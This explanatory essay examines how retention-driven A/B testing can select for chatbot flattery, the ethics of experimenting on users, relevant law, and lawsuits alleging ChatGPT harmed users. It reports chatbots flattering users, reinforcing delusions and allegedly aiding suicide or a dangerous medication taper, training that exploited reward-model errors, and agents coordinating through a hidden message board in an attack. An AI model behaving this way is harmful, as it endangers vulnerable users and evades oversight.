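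So far, this effect has probably been weak. A choice between two versions provides at most one bit of information, far less than a model receives in training. But small steps can add up. Suppose a company tests four versions at a time, keeps the one with the best retention and builds the next four from it. If flattery has a correlation of 0.3 with measured retention, each winner will be about 0.3 standard deviations more flattering than the average candidate. After ten rounds, the chatbot will be about three standard deviations more flattering than at the start, if each set of candidates varies as much as the first and nobody checks for flattery.

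The pressure is much stronger when a company also trains its models on what users like. According to excerpts from the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on these choices did not improve much in science or reasoning. Some staff warned that overusing the choices could make the model unsafe, but engineers continued because users liked those versions.

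OpenAI has commercial reasons to care about retention. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users, and the company set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI says people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. That is surely true of many of them, but retention figures count people who return for other reasons in the same way.

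Meta has documented the most open attempt to optimise chatbots for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch, Meta tested eight of them for seven days each, usually with 10% of traffic in each arm. Seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, which is the amount of use among people who used them.

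The depth figure is less reliable because it leaves out people who did not use the characters, and the new version can change who uses them. If 50 people in the control arm average 20 minutes and the new version attracts 10 more who stay for 2 minutes each, average depth falls to 17 minutes even though nobody spends less time with the characters.

A/B testing also exposed a fault at Meta. Software for predicting users' preferences indicated that they would prefer the twelfth-generation model's answers to its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users. In the A/B test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the prediction software, and they began treating predicted win rates above 65% as a warning sign. The test revealed the fault because it made the model less engaging, but a fault that made the model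 more engaging would have looked like a success.

Nie and colleagues also tracked emoji use, preachy tone, wrongful refusals and other features of the answers, and used safety classifiers and red teaming. Their list of the most important response metrics does not include sycophancy. They counted a rise in positive sentiment from about 45% to 60% of responses as an improvement, which it may have been, but flattery would also raise that number.

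The tests of Ash are evidence that selecting for retention need not increase sycophancy. In each of eight rounds, AI agents studied recent conversations and proposed changes to Ash's standing instructions. Clinicians reviewed the proposals, and the company tested the approved ones against the current version. It kept the version with the best next-day retention, unless automated graders found it less safe or more sycophantic than before. The candidate with 13.78% sycophantic messages had acceptable retention but failed this check. In the versions the company kept, sycophancy stayed between about 1.6% and 2.7%. One winning change, "Honest over agreeable", had a measured gain of 5.12%.

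Multiplying the measured gains gives a total rise in retention of 29.4%, but this is too high. A version that wins a noisy test has usually been lucky as well as good. Zhu and colleagues corrected for this by moving each result towards the average effect of all the candidates, which was 1.02%:

corrected gain = 1.02 + b × (measured gain − 1.02), with b = τ²/(τ² + s²).

Here τ, the estimated spread of the true effects, is 1.88 points, and s is the standard error of the individual test. The first winner had a measured gain of 5.91% and a standard error of 5.00, so b is 0.12 and the corrected gain is 1.63%. Over all eight rounds, the corrected total gain is 13.2%, with an interval from 4.4% to 22.7%.

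It is less clear whether the users' mental health improved. Zhu and colleagues defend retention as a stand-in for better mental health, partly because people who use Ash more tend to show greater improvement in depression scores. In OpenAI's study with MIT, by contrast, heavier users of ChatGPT did worse. Neither pattern proves that use caused the outcome. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that lasting effects on mental health appear too slowly for anyone to test every change against them.

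### Users who leave after a refusal

A safeguard can look like a fault in an A/B test if users leave when the model refuses a request. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) measured how often this happens. Companies cannot easily measure this with an A/B test, because one group would have to receive answers to risky requests that the model would normally refuse.

Kireyev instead used the randomness in how models choose their words, which means the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers an almost identical one. Using two public collections of conversations, he compared how often users sent another message after the model's first reply refused their request and after it answered, adjusting for the content and riskiness of the user's first message.

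He studied 15 models, four of them in two sets of conversations, which gave 19 comparisons. Thirteen were precise enough to use. In seven of those, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop, 17.4 points, was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The drops for two later versions were 13.4 and 9.8 points.

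Users of a model called Koala-13b were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the adjustment reduced that estimate to about 3 points, and the true difference could have been zero. People who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies. If the adjustment missed some other difference between refused and answered requests, the adjusted estimates could also be wrong. The users were also unusually likely to be enthusiasts and testers, so the figures may not apply to ordinary customers.

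Even a small drop in engagement could count against a safeguard. If refusals occur in 1% of conversations and each makes the user 10 percentage points less likely to continue, the share of all users who continue falls by 0.1 points. If about half of users normally continue, a test with roughly 4 million conversations in each arm could detect that drop. The company would see lower engagement, but any harm the refusals prevented would probably be too rare to appear in the results.

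Continuing a conversation is not always a good sign either. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. A retention metric would count the users who sent them as engaged.

### What developers measure now

OpenAI now tests for the behaviour that its 2025 A/B test missed. It says GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. It has also consulted more than 80 licensed mental health experts on a new test of whether a model asks the right questions, recognises urgency and encourages people to seek human help. OpenAI found that in long simulated conversations about self-harm, its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses, up from 86% for an earlier model. There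 is some outside evidence of improvement, as the research organisation Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

A less flattering model can perform worse in other ways. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the model from August. The new version's score also fell from 50.4 to 48.2 on OpenAI's main health test and from 51.73 to 48.68 on mental health.

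The standard error of the new mental health score was about 0.97. If the old score was equally uncertain, the fall is 2.2 standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. OpenAI released the update anyway. That may have been right if the old version's flattery was doing more damage than the new errors would, but OpenAI's release note contained no comparison of flattery in the two versions.

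These published scores come from prepared questions and simulated conversations. In July 2025 Georgetown Law asked which safety metrics OpenAI uses internally and what result the April update had needed for release. Readers still cannot tell from the newer scores which warning metrics OpenAI applies in its A/B tests, or how large an increase in flattery would stop the launch of a model that users seemed to like.

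## The ethics of testing on users without asking them

People in an A/B test usually do not know they are in one. Large technology companies run tens of thousands of experiments a year, according to *Use of Patient-Specific Information for Randomization in Clinical Research*. A university that wanted to compare two ways of talking to distressed people would normally need approval from an ethics committee and then consent from the people themselves.

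### Research ethics and the companies outside it

In the United States, the principles behind these committees come largely from the Belmont Report of 1979. Congress ordered the inquiry that led to the report after news broke that government researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades so they could study the disease.

The report names three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide whether to take part, and giving extra protection to people less able to decide, such as children. Beneficence means keeping risks as low as possible and making sure the likely benefits justify them. Justice means sharing risks and benefits fairly, so that researchers don't run their riskiest studies on whoever is easiest to reach.

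A federal regulation called the Common Rule puts these principles into practice. An institutional review board (IRB), a committee that includes people from outside the research team, must approve a study, and researchers must normally obtain informed consent. But the rule covers only research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and it defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company that pays for its own test to improve its own product is outside the rule on both counts. Separate rules cover trials of medicines and medical devices, whoever pays for them, but regulators don't normally treat a general chatbot as a medical device.

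Under the Common Rule, an IRB can waive consent if the risk is minimal and the study would be impracticable otherwise. A test of button colours would probably qualify. The main thing missing from company tests is therefore an independent person to decide whether the risk is minimal.

### Facebook, Koko and Zurich

Three experiments caused public outcry, for partly different reasons. The worst fault in the University of Zurich's study was deception. Koko, a non-profit emotional support service, tested an AI model on people who were already in distress. Facebook altered what people saw without meaningful consent or independent review.

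| | Facebook | Koko | University of Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | One week in January 2012, published in 2014 | Made public in January 2023 | November 2024 to March 2025 |
| What the experimenters did | Hid some emotional posts from users' news feeds | Let helpers draft replies with GPT-3, an OpenAI model | Posted AI-written arguments on Reddit under false identities |
| Scale | 689,003 users | About 4,000 people and 30,000 messages | More than 1,000 comments |
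| What people knew | Only the general data policy | A label mentioned "Koko Bot" | Nothing |
| Ethics review | Cornell University's IRB decided that its rules did not apply | Apparently none | A faculty committee reviewed the wider project |
| Aftermath | The journal published an expression of concern | Koko withdrew the feature | The university investigated, and the team chose not to publish |

In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether emotions spread through text alone. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from the relevant list. For some users, the software hid each positive post with a probability of 10% to 90% every time the news feed loaded. For others, it did the same with negative posts. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

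When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points. The average post was about 40 words long, so that is about one fewer positive word in every 25 posts. Negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effects. People can write slightly gloomier posts without feeling worse, so the harm to an average user was probably tiny. But the paper mentions only one condition for inclusion, using Facebook in English, and describes no attempt to exclude teenagers or people with depression.

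Kramer and colleagues claimed that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they joined. This claim is hard to defend, because someone who accepts a general policy doesn't learn the purpose or risks of a particular study. Two of the three researchers had been at Cornell, but its IRB decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma (2014), wrote that Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but he was concerned that its practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

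On Koko, volunteers send short messages of support to people in distress. Gizmodo reported that volunteers could have GPT-3 draft a reply, which they then edited, sent or rejected. Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, announced in a Twitter thread, *We provided mental health support to about 4,000 people*, that recipients had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than those people wrote alone, and that response times had halved. According to *ChatGPT used by mental health technology application in an AI experiment* (2023), faster replies matter to a service that was helping about 1,000 people a day during a national shortage of professionals. But if volunteers chose when to use the tool, they may have used it on easier messages, which would make the ratings misleading.

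Morris also wrote that the approach stopped working "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine", according to New England Psychologist's *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users*. Many readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived people. Morris then explained that Koko had told users about the bot when they signed up and had labelled every AI-assisted message.

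If so, Koko gave notice but did not obtain consent. *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023) reports that the label gave no further detail about the bot's role and that users could opt out only by leaving the message unread. Someone who has just asked strangers for help can't easily turn down the reply. Morris believed that the test was exempt from consent requirements, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Mental Health Startup Criticized for AI Use*. Even if he was right about the law, an independent reviewer could have asked for a clearer explanation and a way to choose replies written only by people.

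The Zurich team tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Willison (2025) notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers checked the AI's comments before posting them from dozens of accounts. The AI's personas included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

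These identities were part of the persuasion, so someone who changed their mind about sexual violence because a survivor seemed to disagree with them had relied on false evidence. The team also broke the forum's ban on AI-generated comments. In an apology to the moderators, quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, the team argued that the importance of the topic justified breaking the rule.

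The university's spokeswoman told Ho (2025) of the Washington Post that an ethics committee had reviewed the project, which consisted of four studies. But Notebookcheck reports that the moderators accused the team of switching to arguments tailored to each person, when the committee had authorised arguments based on general values. If they are right, the committee approved a milder study than the one that took place. The university promised to re-examine its review process, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

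The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). A study of old discussions cannot show whether the person who started one would have changed their mind. But the Zurich team could have recruited forum members who agreed to debate with accounts that might be run by AI. Knowing this might have made the members more suspicious, but accepting that modest drawback would have let the team avoid lying to people about rape.

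### The defence of testing

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer, has made the best-known case for company experiments. She argues that when a company changes its product for everyone without a test, it also exposes people to unknown effects without their consent, but nobody learns much because there is no comparison group. *Terracotta*, a paper about a tool for classroom experiments, applies the same reasoning to teachers, whose pupils risk getting an inferior lesson whenever the teacher tries something new.

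*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) uses as its main example a test by Pearson, an education company, which randomly assigned schools to versions of its software with or without encouraging messages to students. The public condemned the test, although nobody had objected when the software showed no messages, and probably nobody would have objected if Pearson had added them for everyone. Students without the messages attempted more problems, so if Pearson had followed its instincts, it might have given everyone the inferior version, the one with messages. In a 2019 talk with the same title, Meyer went further and said that organisations with captive audiences "often have an ethical obligation to experiment".

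A simple calculation supports her. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, and a new version has a 50% chance of causing one more serious harm per 10,000 users each month than the current version. Launching it to everyone would cause an average of 500 extra harms in the first month. Testing it on 5% of users for a month would cause an average of 25, and the company could then cancel the launch if the version proved harmful.

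This defence assumes that the company would otherwise have made the change untested, or kept an existing version that might be just as bad. Koko's test fits fairly well, since the service could have adopted GPT-3 for every message. Facebook's fits in part, because the company was already choosing which posts people saw and could not assume that its usual choice was good for them. The defence fails for the Zurich study. The researchers added a new risk to the forum, since nobody had been planning to fill it with invented survivors of sexual assault.

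### Do people object to the experiment or to its contents?

Meyer and colleagues tested whether the reaction to Pearson was typical. In 16 studies with 5,873 people, participants read about a decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In one case, a hospital director wanted to prevent deadly infections with a safety checklist. Printing it on doctors' badges scored 3.93 on average, and putting it on a poster scored 4.35. Randomly assigning patients to one or the other scored 2.74. In the four experiments where the researchers analysed people's reasons, 18% of those who read about a test complained about missing consent or notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a director or doctor imposing a policy without asking patients made the same complaint.

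Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offer a simpler explanation for why people object to experiments. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each objectionable to 30%, but a random choice between them is objectionable to 60%. They therefore compared each experiment with whichever policy a person liked less. Meyer's participants had each rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the lower rating by pairing ratings from different people. Across seven of the nine scenarios, the experiments averaged 3.48 and the less-liked policies 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. In the other two, they argued, the description of the experiment added something objectionable, such as a doctor who seems unsure how to treat his patients.

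*Critical condition* (2020) reports six studies in which people accepted an experiment whenever they accepted every policy in it, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and a lack of consent. Simonsohn, who co-wrote the paper, concludes in Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?* that companies should not test a policy people would object to outside a test. He thinks Facebook's mistake was to make people's feeds sadder, and that users would have objected even more if it had done this to everybody.

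Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then had 1,955 people rate both policies and the experiment, so there was no need to estimate which policy each person liked less. On average, the experiment still scored lower than the less preferred policy in four of five scenarios, the exception being self-driving cars. Overall, 24% of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. However, while 44% ranked the experiment as the worst option, 37% ranked it as the best.

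Later work has not settled the dispute. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) reports seven further studies with 5,200 people. Only the exact copy of an original study found the effect, according to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. The others changed details such as the wording, rating scales and countries. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the exact copy confirmed the effect, and question whether studies with so many changes can show that it doesn't generalise. *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?* (Dur, Non and colleagues, 2023) found that voters in the Netherlands strongly support experiments with public policy.

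Some people probably object to experiments as such, but the number who do depends heavily on the wording. The two camps agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Meyer defends tests in which each version is acceptable on its own, and Simonsohn tells companies to run only such tests.

It is harder to tell before a test whether two versions of a chatbot are both acceptable than whether two posters are. Anyone can judge a poster by looking at it, but an update to a language model may change hundreds of behaviours, some of which the developer has not noticed. OpenAI could not have asked users in advance whether they would accept the GPT-4o update's flattery, because it had not measured the flattery. A developer therefore has to examine a new version thoroughly before it can claim that the test compares two acceptable versions.

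### Where the defence stops

In medicine, researchers may randomly assign patients to treatments only while experts are uncertain which is better, a condition called equipoise. Meyer and colleagues accept that a trial is generally unethical if one of its treatments is already known to be worse than the care available outside the trial. The same should apply to chatbots. If a company's testers think a new version has a 70% chance of being worse for users and a 30% chance of being better by the same amount, each person who gets it can expect to be worse off. The company would need to get their agreement or improve the version first. It also shouldn't keep a control group on an old version once it has good evidence that the old version is dangerous.

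The defence also depends on what the company measures. Meyer argues that people benefit from what a company learns from a test, but a company that measures only retention learns only about retention. In the calculation above, a company that didn't count harms would cause 25 of them during the test and might then launch the harmful version anyway. The Pearson result has a similar limit, because students who saw no encouragement attempted more problems but did not necessarily learn more mathematics.

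Children and people in distress need more protection, but a random sample of users will include them. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If that rate still held and OpenAI tested a new version on 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, it would be experimenting on about 8,400 people with such signs, whether or not it intended to.

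Excluding vulnerable users from testing would not fully solve the problem. They are difficult to identify reliably, and a company that did exclude them would launch the new version without knowing how it affects them. The principle of justice also counts against exclusion, because these users would miss out on the benefit of the research and still face the risk at launch. A company could begin with simulated conversations, continue with consenting adults under close monitoring, and keep vulnerable users on the older version until the results are in, provided that version is reasonably safe.

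### Four ways to involve users

The easiest way to get consent is through a clause in the terms of service. It covers every user, so the results represent the whole user base, but few people read it, and the usual way to refuse is to stop using the product. A company can reasonably use such a clause to tell people that it tests designs, but the clause can't stand in for consent to an experiment on their emotions, for the reasons that troubled Verma.

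With opt-in testing, people choose to take part after reading what may change. Phang and colleagues used it for their study of 981 people. If only 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users opted in, OpenAI would have 12 million volunteers, more than enough for the largest test discussed earlier, despite the usual objection that too few people volunteer. The harder problem is that the people most at risk are less likely to volunteer, as with OpenAI's planned alpha phase. A company could partly make up for this by widening access slowly after the volunteer test.

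Explaining an experiment fully beforehand can spoil it, because people who know that a test concerns flattery will look out for it. For sensitive topics, *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends informed consent or, where advance disclosure would distort the results, a debriefing. A debriefing lets people complain, withdraw their data and reconsider what they were told. It can't undo the experience, and it works only if it reaches the people affected. The Zurich team informed the moderators, who then had to tell the forum.

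Both sides of the dispute over experiments oppose secrecy. Meyer and colleagues regard secret testing as a poor response to public objections, while Simonsohn advises companies not to be afraid to tell users. A chatbot could have a page listing the tests a person has been in, what changed and what the company learned. Such a page would take little work, and a company reluctant to describe a test there should probably not run it.

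Independent review protects people even when asking them is impractical. A company that ran 20,000 experiments a year would have to review about 55 a day, so its board would need to approve routine categories in advance and examine only tests that could affect users' emotions, health or important decisions. The Zurich case suggests that approval should apply to a specific protocol, and that any change to it should require the board to review the study again. Reviewers would also need access to a test's results and the power to stop it, because they could not do much if they saw only a favourable summary from the product team.

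### What the law requires

Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act come closest to bringing research ethics into AI testing. Article 60 allows developers to test certain high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. It mainly covers systems for listed sensitive uses, including hiring, education, credit, policing and migration. The developer must submit a test plan to the national authority and obtain its approval. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law requires explicit authorisation. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once for up to six more. The developer must protect participants who are vulnerable because of their age or disability, and must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

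Article 61 requires freely given informed consent before a person takes part in a test. The developer has to explain its purpose, conditions and expected length, any inconvenience, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Participants can refuse, or leave at any time without giving a reason, and under Article 60 they can then have their personal data deleted. The developer must date and document the consent and give the participant a copy. The main exception is for law enforcement, where asking for consent would make some tests impossible.

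The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Articles 60 and 61. In July 2026 an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Those requirements are in a different chapter, so the starting date for the two articles did not change. The rules for testing high-risk systems therefore took effect before the requirements that the tests are meant to check.

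Most chatbot tests fall outside these articles. A general chatbot doesn't become a high-risk system just because someone asks it for career advice. The articles also concern systems that are not yet on the market, while companies usually run A/B tests on products already in use. The Act defines real-world testing as a way to check whether a system meets the Act's requirements, but an A/B test of tone is meant to find out which version users prefer. But a new chatbot built to screen job applicants could be covered. European data protection law applies to the personal data in any of these tests, though consent is only one of several legal grounds it accepts.

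In the United States, the proposed DETOUR Act (Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act) would regulate the ordinary experiments that companies run on users. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Deb Fischer, a Republican, introduced it in 2019, and it was reintroduced in 2021 and 2023 but did not pass. The original bill applied to online services with more than 100 million monthly users. It would have barred them from sorting users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without each person's informed consent, and a clause in a general service agreement would not have counted as consent. It would also have required them to disclose experiments meant to increase engagement and to set up independent review boards.

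Of the three cases, the bill would have covered only Facebook's. Koko was far too small, and the Zurich researchers did not run Reddit. The bill's consent rule could also be too broad, because even a test of button colours is a study of behaviour. If companies had to ask every user before each such test, many would just make the change for everyone, which is what Meyer warns about. The review boards and regular disclosure are the more useful part of the bill, since they would make companies explain their riskier tests without stopping the trivial ones.

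### A button, a tone and a crisis

Suppose a company wants to know whether people find a blue "send" button more easily than a grey one. It can describe both versions in a sentence, and neither is likely to hurt anyone, so a general notice that it tests designs is enough and Meyer's defence applies in full. This no longer holds if the button connects people to a crisis line, because someone could die if the colour made them overlook it.

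A test of a warmer tone needs more care, because people use chatbots for personal advice and warmth can easily turn into flattery. Before the test, the company should measure both versions for sycophancy against a fixed standard and drop any version that fails. It should then ask adults to opt in, tell them that the chatbot's manner may change, and let them switch back at any time. When it judges the results, the company should consider not only return visits but also whether people got accurate answers and whether the heaviest users talked for longer. If it doesn't want to ask for consent, it should have to persuade an independent reviewer that the change is too small to matter.

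A test of crisis responses could be justified if it compared two approaches that clinicians consider sound. One version might give a hotline number immediately, and the other might first ask what has happened, then suggest whom to call. Clinicians don't all agree on which is better, so a good trial might save lives. Every version should tell users how to reach human help. Retention would be a dangerous measure of success, because a user who leaves the chat to phone a friend would count as a failure.

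People in a crisis can't calmly consider a consent form. The company could ask adults for consent when they set up their accounts, and later check that they still agree. US rules for medical trials also allow some emergency research without individual consent, but only if patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and participants stand to benefit. Researchers must first consult the community and announce the trial publicly. A company that relies on similar reasoning should accept similar duties, including appointing an independent committee that monitors the results and can stop the test.

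To test on teenagers, the company would normally need their agreement and a parent's permission. Under the Common Rule, a review board can waive parental permission where requiring it would not protect the child, as with the fictional girl whose father would react violently, but the board must substitute another protection. A product team should not make that decision alone. Without such a board, the company should compare the two responses in simulated conversations, have clinicians judge which is safer, and give every teenager that one.

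## Weighing harm done before it can be corrected

A developer that relies on its users to reveal a fault accepts that the fault will harm some of them first. The number harmed depends on how often people report the harm, how many reports the developer needs before it acts, how quickly the harm spreads and how long the repair takes.

### From the first injury to the fix

Suppose an alarm needs k reports, and a share q of the people harmed send one. By the time the alarm goes off, the fault has harmed about k/q people on average. If it harms r people a day and the fix takes f days, the total is about

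k/q + r × f.

With k = 10, the first part is 1,000 people if 1% of those harmed report it, and 20 if half do. This number does not depend on r, so a fault that spreads slowly takes longer to set off the alarm but harms just as many people before it does.

Staged release therefore mainly reduces the second part. The rates in this table are invented. The fault harms 100 people a day if everyone has the new model, or one a day if 1% of users have it, and takes five days to fix.

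| Share of harm reported | Who has the model | Harmed before the alarm | Harmed during the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Everyone | 1,000, over 10 days | 500 |
| 1% | 1% of users | 1,000, over almost three years | 5 |
| 50% | Everyone | 20, over about five hours | 500 |
| 50% | 1% of users | 20, over 20 days | 5 |

Staging cuts the number of people harmed from 520 to 25 when reporting is good. With poor reporting, it cuts the number from 1,500 to 1,005, and only if the developer keeps the model at 1% of users for almost three years, which no company would do. If the company ended the stage after two weeks, the fault would have harmed 14 people and produced an average of 0.14 reports. The company would probably see nothing wrong and launch the model to everyone, harming another 1,500 people.

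Two weeks is rather short even if half of the people harmed send a report. The company could expect seven reports and would have only a 17% chance of getting the ten needed to start an investigation. Extending the stage to four weeks would raise that chance to 89%. Keeping the stage at two weeks but investigating after three reports would raise it to 97%. A developer should therefore investigate after fewer reports during a stage than after a full launch.

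The formula leaves out several delays. If people report a harm 30 days after it occurs, a fully released model harms another 3,000 people in the meantime. Staff also have to notice the reports among ordinary complaints. If 400 similar complaints arrive on a normal day, chance will move the daily count by about 20, so ten extra would not stand out. Reading the reports can add a further delay. If 1,000 flagged conversations arrive each day and staff can read 900, the backlog reaches 9,000 after 90 days. A new conversation then waits ten days to be read, and the fault can harm 1,000 more people in that time.

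A developer can also search conversations itself, as OpenAI now does for signs of suicide and self-harm. In the example, finding 50% of the harm instead of 1% spares 980 people after a full launch. That is about twice as many as a staged launch spares when reporting is poor.

### Why alarms come late

OpenAI recognised the flattery in its April 2025 update within days, because anyone could see it in a screenshot. Delusions are harder to notice, and people who have them often can't explain what is happening.

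The Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an Observer investigation, describes Jim, a 51-year-old English sign-maker who became convinced in spring 2025 that xAI's chatbot Grok was alive. He stopped sleeping, and several hospitals sent him home. His family encouraged him to use his laptop because nothing else kept him still. Jim suspected the chatbot, but nobody understood him when he tried to say so. After he entered a psychiatric facility, staff let him keep his devices. He learned of similar cases months later from a news article. His doctors now believe his long conversations with Grok led to a psychotic episode.

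Throughout that time, neither his family nor his doctors could have sent xAI a useful report. The Human Line, a support group, had collected 376 self-reported cases involving various chatbots by April 2026. These cases come only from people who connected the episode to a chatbot and found the group, so nobody can estimate from them how common such episodes are.

Reporting a problem doesn't guarantee that the company will act on it. Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter who believed he had found a formula that would break the internet, tried without success to tell OpenAI what had happened to him. According to Futurism, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, advised the company to staff its support teams with people trained to handle such experiences. He also said OpenAI's existing safety tools could easily have flagged the conversation.

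OpenAI also had a warning from its own research. After its study with MIT, safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and the idea was set aside until months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. The criticism was fair, but a break reminder takes little work to add and is easy to remove, so OpenAI could reasonably have tried one on weaker evidence than it would need to withdraw a model.

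In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI noticed the danger months before the attack. About a dozen employees discussed telling the police about the user's descriptions of gun violence, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned the user's account but found a second one only after the shooting. Faster detection would not have helped much here without a better rule for how to respond.

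A correction can also exist long before it reaches every user. In January 2026 Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old woman with severe epilepsy, asked ChatGPT about reducing her medication. Her parents' lawsuit alleges that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for stopping the medication within about 25 days, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. She died on or about 12 February, and the medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from consumer ChatGPT on 13 February, six months after GPT-5 had replaced it as the default. The company says newer models are better at recognising when someone may need urgent attention. In the formula, f should therefore run until people stop using the faulty version, which may be long after a better one is released.

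Other developers can learn from a fault only once they hear about it. TNW criticised OpenAI for not disclosing a May 2026 incident in which AI agents coordinated through a public wiki. The incident happened two months before agents used a hidden message board in the attack on Hugging Face.

### What the lawsuits claim and what courts have decided

Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide and helped him prepare for it. According to Orlins's *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, they also allege in their complaint that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. If that is true, the conversations continued even after the software had repeatedly flagged the danger.

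OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company blames what it calls his misuse of the product, since its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm. It also says that he had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT, that he had sought help from people around him, and that the complaint quotes his conversations selectively. It has submitted fuller logs, but they are sealed. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, according to Orlins.

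No court ruling reported by early December 2026 settles which account is right. In late January a San Francisco judge coordinated the case with about a dozen others so that one court could handle their shared questions, a procedural decision that implies nothing about fault. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, and MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12. By 1 December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

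The parents of Mathias Habib are suing OpenAI over his death at 15. They allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died and that nobody alerted them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

Other cases concern people who were not using ChatGPT themselves:

- Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Both estates allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including the belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside hers, because the two raise different questions, Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. He did not decide whether the allegations are true.
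- Plaintiffs have filed 37 lawsuits in California over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, alleging that OpenAI failed to act on warnings, according to OECD's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting* (2026).
- A woman has sued over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).
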